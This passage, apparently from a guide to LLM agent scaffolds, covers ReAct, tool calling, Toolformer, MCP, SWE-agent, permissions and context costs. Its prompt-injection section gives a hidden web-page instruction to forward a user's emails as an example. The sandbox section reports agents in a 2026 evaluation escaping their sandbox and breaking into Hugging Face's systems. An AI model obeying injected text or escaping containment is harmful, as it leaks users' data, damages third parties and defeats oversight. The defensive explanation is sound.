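ReAct beat the action-only prompt on both tests, so the thoughts seem to have helped the model use Wikipedia. It also beat chain-of-thought on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a small detail. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both chain-of-thought and a prompt with no reasoning or searching. Every prompted method scored far below the best trained systems, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. Those systems learned from about 140,000 examples for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER, according to *ReAct*, a summary on Google's research blog (Yao and Cao, 2022).

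### How each method fails

To understand the HotpotQA result, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories. For both ReAct and chain-of-thought, they picked 50 that ended in a correct answer and 50 that ended in an incorrect one. They sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts or reasoning) | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
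| Search found nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
| Right answer that didn't match the label precisely | 29% | 28% |

The percentages in the ReAct column can't come from exactly 50 trajectories with one cause each, because they would then all be even numbers, so the figures are best read as approximate.

The table gives shares of failures, not of all questions. ReAct failed on 72.6% of HotpotQA questions, so reasoning errors affected roughly 34% of all questions. For chain-of-thought, hallucination affected roughly 40%. Based on the last row, both methods may have done better than their scores suggest. Counting the answers in that row as correct would put each method at a little under 50%.

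A model can reach the right answer using invented facts or reasoning, so the researchers checked the correct answers separately. They found this problem in 14% of the correct answers from chain-of-thought and 6% of those from ReAct.

ReAct therefore mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Facts from Wikipedia reduced hallucination, but the fixed format left the model less freedom in how to reason, and an unhelpful search result could disrupt the rest of the run. In one common failure, peculiar to ReAct, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the model always output the most likely token. Repeating an action on Wikipedia also tends to return the same text, which gives the model little new information that could lead to a different action.

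### Two rules for combining ReAct with voting

The two methods fail for different reasons, so one can back up the other. Yao and colleagues tried both orders, with a simple rule for when to switch.

Under one rule, the scaffold runs ReAct first. If the model hasn't submitted an answer within seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER, it switches to a self-consistency vote. Allowing more steps had not improved ReAct's results. This order scored highest on HotpotQA, at 35.1%.

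The other rule starts with the vote. The program samples n chains of thought and runs ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than n/2 votes. With 21 samples, that means ten votes or fewer. This order worked best on FEVER, scoring 64.6%. Either combination needed only three to five samples to match a plain vote with 21 samples, although that count doesn't include the calls ReAct makes.

The second rule treats disagreement among samples as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. If most samples share a mistake, the scaffold accepts it without searching.

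### Household tasks and online shopping

ReAct's largest gains came on tasks that are mainly about taking actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a pan, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. A house can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert player may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that meets a customer's description. The prompts contained two examples for ALFWorld and one for WebShop.

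| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Trained by imitation | 37% | 29.1% |
| Trained by imitation and reinforcement learning | n/a | 28.7% |
| Human experts | n/a | 59.6% |

Each prompting method's ALFWorld score is the best from six versions of its prompt. ReAct averaged 57% over its six, and its worst version, at 48%, still beat the best action-only version. The trained system in the table, BUTLER, had learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. ReAct's lead over it is less impressive because other researchers had already done much better by training GPT-2 on 3,553 tasks. Yao and colleagues left that result out because the model had trained on all the task types together.

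The ReAct paper also tested whether the content of the thoughts matters. In one version, the thoughts in the examples could only restate the goal and the current subgoal. They couldn't include when a subgoal was complete, what the next one should be, or where an object was likely to be. With this restriction, the best score fell from 71% to 53%. In another experiment, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought in a failing run and added hints to a later one, and the agent then completed the task.

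ReAct also worked with other models, though unevenly. *ReAct Prompting*, the project's code page, reports that a version of GPT-3 scored higher than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4%) but lower on FEVER (54%) and WebShop (35.8%). With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompting methods on HotpotQA, but further training made it the best.

### Do the thoughts do the work, or the examples?

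In the ALFWorld experiments, the examples always came from the same type of task as the test. An agent that had to heat something saw two examples of heating something. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that this resemblance explains ReAct's success, and that the thoughts contribute little. They took the original prompts, changed only the examples, and ran them on newer models. A longer version of the study, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added an action-only comparison and WebShop. These are some of its ALFWorld results:

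| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

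The placebo sentence, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", contains nothing about the task. Using it in place of real thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models' scores and improved GPT-4's. Every model's score fell sharply when the examples came from another type of task, even though the task types share most of their actions. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6% but barely changed GPT-3.5 Instruct's.

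There is strong evidence that these models depended on closely matching examples, but the dependence doesn't seem specific to ReAct. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version with all thoughts at the start also fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type. The weakness may apply to few-shot prompting in general, but the researchers didn't report results for an action-only prompt with mismatched examples.

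The evidence against the usefulness of the thoughts is weaker. The model still reasons before it acts when the thoughts are moved to the start, and Bhambri and colleagues point out that moving them is possible only because the household doesn't change by itself. It would not have helped with the High Plains question, where the fourth thought depended on the third observation. The placebo also nearly halved Claude 3 Opus's score, from 56.6% to 30%. That comparison covers only 60 tasks, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

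Bhambri and colleagues' scores also partly measure how well a model keeps to a format. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in every condition because it added explanations that the game couldn't interpret as actions, and the researchers chose not to write a more tolerant parser for one model. On WebShop, every model scored below 10% with or without thoughts, far below PaLM's 40%. The researchers suggest that their randomly chosen shopping tasks resembled the example less. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the original experiment also used a single example for 500 varied tasks. Some other difference in the set-up is at least as plausible.

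An independent test by Kim and colleagues is the closest thing to a reply. GPT-4o could play ALFWorld in this test, completing 76.1% of tasks without thoughts and 85.1% with ReAct. Llama 3.1 70B went from 53.7% to 81.3%, and two smaller models improved by 7 to 10 points. The results suggest that thoughts can help, but they don't address the objection about resemblance, because these prompts also contained an example adapted from earlier work.

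Kim and colleagues also found tasks that an agent solved without writing thoughts but failed when it wrote them. In one, the agent kept returning to a cabinet it had already searched for a bar of soap, because it planned to do so in its thoughts. They changed the instruction so that each thought describes the agent's current state in relation to its goal, instead of planning the next action. This raised GPT-4o's score to 93.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 29.1% to 60.5%. The researchers were testing their own method, but a difference that large is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters. The critics were probably still right about the examples.

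### ReAct in the agents of 2026

The ReAct loop is still standard. The 2026 survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* calls alternating reasoning and action the "canonical control loop" for prompt-based tool use.

Worked examples matter less now that models can follow a written description of the format. *DeReAct* (2026) uses the same ReAct prompt for general research questions and for repairing software. The prompt tells the model to write exactly one thought and one action per response, and not to plan several steps ahead. The ALFWorld prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) describes the cycle in three short steps and lists the available actions at every turn. It contains no similar example for the agent to copy, though the agent could still benefit from similar tasks in its training data, especially as ALFWorld has been public since 2020.

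Reasoning models are trained to produce thoughts, so they need no special prompt to do so. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes a typical step in which the model produces its reasoning, a message and sometimes several tool calls at once, and the scaffold runs the calls and appends all the results. The calls use a structured format instead of `search[...]`. Runs are also far longer than the seven steps that Yao and colleagues allowed on HotpotQA. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes agents working through hundreds of alternating reasoning and action steps.

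How often an agent should stop to reason is still open. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as controllers of embodied agents, which move and act in a physical or simulated space. Reasoning before each action improved perception and planning but reduced success on tasks that need precise movements, such as alignment and navigation. This fits ReAct's original decision to use fewer thoughts in tasks with many routine actions.

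Strict alternation also wastes time, because the model produces no reasoning while an action is running. *Second Thought* (2026) has the model write short, self-contained thoughts in parallel while it waits. When the observation arrives, the scaffold passes the completed thoughts to the next round of reasoning.

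## Tool use: how text becomes action

ReAct's actions were lines of text such as `search[High Plains]`. Most scaffolds now use a stricter format that AI companies train their models to produce.

### One call from start to finish

In the leap-year example, the model opened `dates.py` with a tool named `read_file`. If the scaffold used Anthropic's API (the service through which programs call the company's models), the programmer would first define the tool in JSON, a text format for structured data:

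```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Returns the full text of one file in the project. Use it before editing a file. It cannot open files outside /project.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Absolute path, e.g. /project/tests.py"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The definition becomes part of the prompt. According to *Define tools*, Anthropic's API builds a system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context, from formatting rules, the tool definitions and any instructions the developer has written. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that its API also puts the definitions in the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on. Every definition therefore takes up context, and the developer pays for it on every call.

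Anthropic considers a tool's description by far the most important factor in how well a model uses the tool, and recommends at least three or four sentences. Its example of a bad description, "Gets the stock price for a ticker", leaves out the currency, the exchanges covered and when to use the tool. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets.

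When the model needs the file, it outputs a call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "read_file",
  "input": { "path": "/project/dates.py" }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the file yet. The scaffold parses the call and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. Then it checks that the action is allowed, which in this case means that the path is inside the project folder. For tools that send email, change a database or move money, the developer guide *Tool Use Concepts* recommends validating the arguments and considering a confirmation step before destructive operations.

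If the call passes, the scaffold runs an ordinary function that opens the file, and sends back the result:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "def is_leap(year):\n    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0"
}
```

The identifier links the result to its call, which matters when the model outputs several calls at once. A result can also contain images or documents. The scaffold has to place the result directly after the call in the context.

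Some tools skip part of this sequence. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's computers and return their results within the same response. With a server tool, the developer's code cannot inspect or refuse an individual call before it runs.

### When the format is wrong

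Earlier Claude models wrote their tool calls as tagged plain text. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes how a stop sequence, a string that ends the output when the model produces it, stopped the model after the call so the developer's program could run the function. That program also had to handle any formatting mistakes.

APIs can now prevent malformed calls by restricting which tokens the model can sample. Suppose a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit. When the model reaches that argument, it might assign a probability of 50% to "celsius", 30% to "kelvin" and 20% to "fahrenheit". The sampling program sets the probability of "kelvin" to zero and rescales the others to 71% and 29%. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a strict mode that guarantees that calls match the tool's schema.

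The guarantee covers only the form of the call, so `/project/date.py` is a valid string even if no such file exists. OpenAI recommends designing tools so that there is less to get wrong. Replacing separate `on` and `off` arguments with a single one, for example, prevents a call from setting a light to both at once. If the program already has the order number, it should fill that in instead of having the model supply it.

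Without strict mode, or if the tool fails, the scaffold can return an error as the observation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter", sent with a flag that marks it as an error. Claude will typically retry two or three times with corrections before giving up and apologising. Good error messages include the next step, such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds", because the model has no other information about what went wrong.

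Developers can also control whether the model calls a tool. By default, the model's output determines this, but some models accept a setting that forces a call to a particular tool. Anthropic's API forces the call by writing the start of the model's output, so the model produces no reasoning before the call. Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models reject the setting.

### Toolformer: learning when to call

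A model that makes its own tool calls must learn when a call is useful. WebGPT learned this from recordings of people, and ReAct from a few handwritten trajectories. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead had a model produce its own training data. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and its five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

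The method inserts tool calls into ordinary web text. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a good call is `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29%", because it returns 0.29. The researchers gave GPT-J a few examples of such insertions and had it propose many more. A program then ran all the proposed calls and kept the ones whose results made the rest of the text easier to predict.

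The filter uses a weighted loss for the tokens xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁ and so on that follow the call:

**L(z) = -Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)**

Here z is extra text placed in front, and p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The weights w shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens, so a result has to be useful almost immediately. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The filter keeps the call if

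**L⁻ - L⁺ ≥ τ**

for some threshold τ. If only one token counted, and the result raised its probability from 20% to 60%, the difference would be ln 3, or about 1.1.

A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. A pointless division of 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" scored -0.02. The filter wasn't perfect, since a Wikipedia search prompted by an advertisement for a "fast train to success" scored 0.92 even though it returned facts about a 1971 pop single.

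Training GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls raised its score on ASDiv, a set of math word problems, from 7.5% to 40.4%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. With tool calls switched off, the trained model still scored 14.8%, so seeing many worked calculations may have slightly improved its own arithmetic.

It is less clear how well Toolformer learned *when* to call a tool. Normally, a model starts a call only if the token that opens one is the most likely next token. Schick and colleagues loosened this rule to let the model start a call whenever that token was among the ten most likely. On one test of factual knowledge, this raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%, and accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. Under the normal rule, the model had tended to skip the tool on questions it could answer without it, and the looser rule removed most of that selectiveness.

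Toolformer could make only one call per question. It couldn't refine a failed search, and it couldn't pass one tool's result to another because its training examples contained no such chains. The method also needed more than a million documents to produce only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Developers have since moved to training models on whole trajectories, often with reinforcement learning.

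### Connecting outside services

Each named function needs code to carry it out. If ten AI applications each need to reach 20 services, such as calendars and databases, their developers could end up writing 200 connectors. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, in November 2024 to reduce this duplication. With MCP, each service needs only one server and each application only one client, so developers write 30 pieces of software instead of 200.

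When the application connects, its client requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a name, a description and a schema for each, much as in the `read_file` definition, and the scaffold copies them into the prompt. If the model outputs a call to one of them, the scaffold forwards it to the server and adds the reply to the context. An MCP tool looks like any other tool to the model, but a third party wrote its description, which is now part of the prompt.

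### Code as the action

With named functions, the model usually has to see one result before it can use it in the next call. Finding the warmest of 30 cities takes 30 weather calls, and all 30 results enter the context. If the model can write Python instead, two lines are enough:

```python
temps = {city: get_weather(city) for city in cities}
print(max(temps, key=temps.get))
```

The scaffold runs the code and returns one city name. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, called this approach CodeAct and compared it with JSON calls and with calls in a fixed text format. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks, most of which required several tools, and gave no examples. Each run could last up to ten turns. These are the success rates for some of the models:

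| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. The newer GPT-4 solved 18 more tasks with code than with JSON, a gap too large to be due to chance. It also needed fewer turns, averaging 5.5 with code and 7.6 with JSON. Most of the open models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in any format, so they add little to the comparison.

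Code may work better because it can combine tools and because models have seen a huge amount of it in training. To isolate the effect of familiarity, Wang and colleagues ran another test in which every task needed just one call. For most models, code still did at least as well as the alternatives. JSON was consistently the weakest format for open models but did reasonably well with commercial ones, perhaps because their developers had trained them on it. Since such training is now standard, JSON's disadvantage on simple calls has probably shrunk. Code's advantage in combining tools, which comes from loops and variables, depends less on familiarity.

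Current APIs support a mix of the two. OpenAI offers tools that take free text, such as a block of Python, so the model doesn't have to wrap its code in JSON.

### Controlling a screen

Much software has no API, so an agent must use it as a person would. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which outputs an action such as a click at certain coordinates, a keystroke or a scroll. The scaffold performs the action and takes another screenshot. Anthropic packages this as a fixed set of tools that a developer can add with a single entry.

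Operating a program through its screen works with almost any software, but it is slow. Moving a meeting takes one call to a calendar function, but may take half a dozen clicks on a screen, each with a new screenshot for the model to process. A click can also miss, or the page can change between the screenshot and the click. Using the screen therefore makes sense only when there is no better option.

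Some work needs both coding and screen control. A programmer who builds a web page, for example, edits the code in one window and checks the result in another. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software tasks that combine the two in the same run, and scores them by running fixed tests on the finished software.

### SWE-agent: an interface designed for a model

The shell, the text interface where programmers type commands, can do almost anything on a computer, but in 2024 models often used it badly. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models are a new kind of user and need software designed for them. A model has to process every token, including irrelevant text that a person could ignore on a cluttered screen, and that text can make its output worse.

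SWE-agent was tested on SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Using GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the tasks. The previous best, a system that retrieved relevant files and wrote a fix without running anything, had solved 3.8%.

SWE-agent runs on top of a shell and adds a small set of commands:

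- The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the file's total length and how many lines lie above and below.
- The editor replaces a range of lines in one command and then displays the new version. A linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, inspects each edit. If an edit introduces a serious error such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards it and returns the error with the code before and after.
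- The search commands list matches briefly. If there are more than 50, they return none and suggest a narrower search.

There are smaller adjustments too. When a command succeeds silently, as many shell commands do, the scaffold returns a sentence confirming that it ran.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on a subset of 300 tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved |
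|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Editor without the linter | 15.0% |
| No editor (shell commands only for editing) | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, no worked example | 7.3% |

One percentage point is only three tasks, so the smaller differences could be partly chance. The editor clearly mattered, because without it SWE-agent did no better than a plain shell, even though it still had its viewer and search commands. Edits in a shell either rewrite the whole file or use substitution commands that give no feedback, so the model could break something without any sign of the error appearing in its context.

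An agent that saw search results one by one did worse than an agent with no search commands. The one-by-one design imitated the search function in an ordinary code editor. A person would skim a few matches and stop, but the agent tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

The linter addressed another common failure, faulty edits. The scaffold rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. The failure itself may not explain the whole drop, since edits may fail more often on harder tasks.

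Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent outperformed a plain shell agent by 10.7 percentage points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example. When both have one, the difference is 7 points, which is still large for a change that doesn't alter the model.

### Back to the plain shell

Members of the same team later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops almost all of this. Its only tool is bash, the most common shell. The scaffold runs each command separately and returns the output. According to SWE-agent's project page, mini-SWE-agent is "radically simpler" than other agents, including the original, and doesn't need a model's tool-calling interface. Its second version did switch from parsing commands out of the text to structured tool calls. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent as the standard set-up for comparing models.

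The shell has hardly changed since 2024, so the explanation must lie mainly in the models. SWE-agent's special commands made up for particular weaknesses in the models of the time. GPT-4 Turbo struggled to edit several lines with shell commands, but current models can write a short script that makes the change and prints the result to check it. They have also had far more training on shell sessions, including sessions where something goes wrong. Once a model handles the shell reliably, custom commands help less and can rule out useful combinations. With a shell, as with Python in CodeAct, a model can search, filter and count in one action.

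Purpose-built scaffolds still beat minimal ones in some comparisons on harder benchmarks. The original lesson, that software designed for people can be a poor fit for models, may also apply elsewhere. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes interfaces like SWE-agent's as transitional and proposes redesigning software itself so that programs can call it directly.

### Too many tools

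Tool definitions take up context even if the model never uses the tools. Five MCP servers with 20 tools each, at 200 tokens per definition, would add 20,000 tokens to every model call. The model also has to pick the right tool out of 100, some of which may do nearly the same thing. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft limit. With larger collections, the model can use a search tool to find and load definitions as it needs them. Anthropic recommends combining related tools, for example replacing separate tools for creating, reviewing and merging pull requests with one that takes the action as an argument.

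*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The agent, d0, belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel and answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Vercel reported that an agent with access to bash outperformed the sophisticated one it had spent months building.

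ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports a cut from 18 tools to 1, rather than from 15 to 2, and adds that the new version was 3.5 times faster and used 37% fewer tokens. Neither cut matches the 80% in the title, since the first removes 94% of the tools and the second removes 87%. The two accounts may differ on whether to count a tool for running the database queries.

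The success rates are also weak evidence. If the test had only five questions, the rise from 80% to 100% would be one more correct answer. When it cut the number of tools, Vercel also replaced an elaborate prompt and gave the model direct access to the files that describe the company's data, so having fewer tools may not be what helped.

Bash is not always the better choice. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* compared agents on questions about GitHub issues and pull requests. One agent queried a database, while another used bash on the same data in files. The database agent was more accurate, as you would expect on questions that involve matching and counting records.

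### Prompt injection

The developer's instructions, the user's request and every observation reach the model in one sequence of tokens. If an observation contains text that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection in September 2022.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden a line telling AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails. The user never sees the line, but the scaffold includes it in the observation. If the model then outputs a call to the email tool, that call looks just like a legitimate one. The same attack can arrive in an email, a code comment, a calendar invitation or the description of an MCP tool.

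Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never interprets data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Special tokens mark where a tool result begins and ends, and developers train models to disregard instructions inside it. This makes models less likely to obey those instructions but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

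For this reason, a low attack success rate in tests is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also change their wording after each failure, which a test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't capture.

The damage depends on what else the agent can do. Willison has pointed to a particularly dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads untrusted web pages but has no private data and no way to send messages can still produce a wrong summary, but it can't leak anything. A developer can reduce the risk by removing one of the three, even if the model is still as easy to fool.

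### Permissions and sandboxes

Writing "never delete any records" in the prompt makes deletion less likely, but an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake can still lead to it. If the developer instead gives the agent a database account that can only read, the database will reject a deletion whatever the model outputs. Vercel took this approach with d0, which queries the company's data through a read-only schema.

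The scaffold can enforce some limits itself, for example by rejecting a path outside the project folder. This works well for named functions, because each does one known thing, but poorly for a shell. The flexibility that makes a plain shell so effective also makes it hard to judge a command from its text. A scaffold might allow `find` because it searches for files, but the same command can delete them if the model adds one option. A script can do anything that its user account can.

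Developers therefore run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine that contains only the files the task needs and has limited network access or none. The agent can run any command there, and recovering from a disastrous one takes little more than a restart. A sandbox also reduces the need to ask a person for approval. Frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard, because people who have approved 50 harmless commands tend not to read the next one carefully.

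*Agent harness engineering* (Vaykhansky and Shaket, 2026) separates the parts of a scaffold that better models can take over from those they cannot. The history of SWE-agent suggests that capable models have less need for special editing commands. But models cannot take over permissions and sandboxes, because a limit that depends on the model's cooperation fails when the model does something wrong. More capable models also put more strain on these limits. In July 2026, a leading AI company was evaluating agents when they escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

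## Context management: what the model sees at each step

The scaffold also controls what text the model receives on each call. The simplest policy is to send the full history every time. That worked for the five calls of the leap-year example, but over a long run it becomes expensive, and models tend to do worse as the text gets longer.

### The cost of resending everything

Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context. The first call reads k tokens, the second 2k and the Nth Nk, so the whole run reads

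**k + 2k + … + Nk = k · N(N + 1)/2**

With k = 2,000 and N = 100, that is 10.1 million tokens, although the trajectory itself is only 200,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

Compaction, which replaces an earlier part of the trajectory with a shorter summary, stops this growth. Suppose the scaffold compacts the context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000. The first 25 steps read 650,000 tokens, as before. The context then climbs from 12,000 back to 50,000 over the next 20 steps, which read 620,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. A run of 100 steps has room for three of these cycles and 15 steps of a fourth, which read 390,000:

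650,000 + 3 × 620,000 + 390,000 = 2.9 million

This leaves out the 200,000 tokens read by the four calls that write the summaries. With compaction, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. A run of 1,000 steps reads about 31 million tokens instead of a billion.

Prompt caching makes resending cheaper. As a transformer processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next prompt begins with the same tokens, the provider can reuse the stored values. According to the developer page OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million input tokens cost $10 normally, $12.50 when the provider stores them in the cache and $1 when it reads them back. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 for ordinary input and $0.20 for cache reads. The 100-step run would then cost:

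| | GPT-6 Astra, no caching | GPT-6 Astra, caching | Fable 5.2, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | $101.00 | $12.40 | $3.58 |
| Compaction at 50,000 tokens | $33.00 | $7.86 | $4.09 |

The second row includes the summaries, assuming the model writes 10,000 new tokens for each one. Both rows leave out the model's other output, and the Fable 5.2 figures leave out any surcharge for storing tokens. With Fable 5.2, compaction makes this run slightly more expensive, because a summary token costs 200 times as much as a cached token.

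Caching lowers the price of reusing tokens, but they still take up the same amount of the context window and affect each new token exactly as if the model had just processed them. Caching also gives developers a reason not to edit the history, since a change near the beginning makes all the stored values after it useless.

### Why long contexts hurt before they are full

In late 2026, the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. GPT-6 Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input. OpenAI doubles its input prices for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a window of 1 million tokens. The 200,000-token trajectory above would fit in either window, but accuracy often falls well before the window is full, which developers call context rot.

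One possible cause is attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens. Each earlier token gets a score, and a token with score s receives this share of the attention:

**a = eˢ / (eˢ + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))**

The sum covers all the other tokens. If the relevant token scores 10 and 10,000 unrelated tokens score 0, the relevant token receives 69% of the attention. If the only other token also scored 10, the relevant token would receive just 50%. A real model computes many such shares in every layer, but the example shows why similar text might do more damage than a lot of irrelevant text.

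Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five small open models could find a fact in a long prompt. Each prompt asked for a code given in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", which was surrounded by other text. With neutral filler, one model answered at least 96% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. With filler that gave codes for the river and other things, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

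That fall in accuracy is less informative than it looks, because nearly all of it came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and nothing in the prompt showed which code was right. When the other sentences only gave codes for other things, accuracy stayed at 97% or more, though Liu could measure this only up to about 2,000 tokens. Agents face similar conflicts, for example when the context contains a file both before and after an edit, but there the order shows which version is current.

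Newer models are much better at telling similar passages apart. In the MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one. With 512,000 to a million tokens of context, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Researchers disagree about whether length does harm by itself. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reported that longer inputs reduced the performance of five models by 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. In one experiment they hid the filler from the model's attention but kept its positions, so the relevant text was still far away. Liu found that hiding filler this way lowered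 one small model's score on the code task by 46 percentage points, whereas leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. The harm may therefore come from the gap in positions, which models don't encounter in training. But Liu also found that blank space lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%, so length can sometimes be harmful.

Irrelevant text seems to have little effect on large recent models. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which researchers padded a set of abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. When the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

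Long runs can also go wrong because they involve many steps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. With the full history in context, each doubling of the number of transactions multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. With a shortened history, it multiplied them by 0.50, so removing text made the decline steeper. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the tasks were artificial. But *ProgramDistill* (2026) found something similar in coding. Tasks that required more interdependent repairs were harder even when the contexts were about the same length.

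### LOCA-bench: the same task in a larger environment

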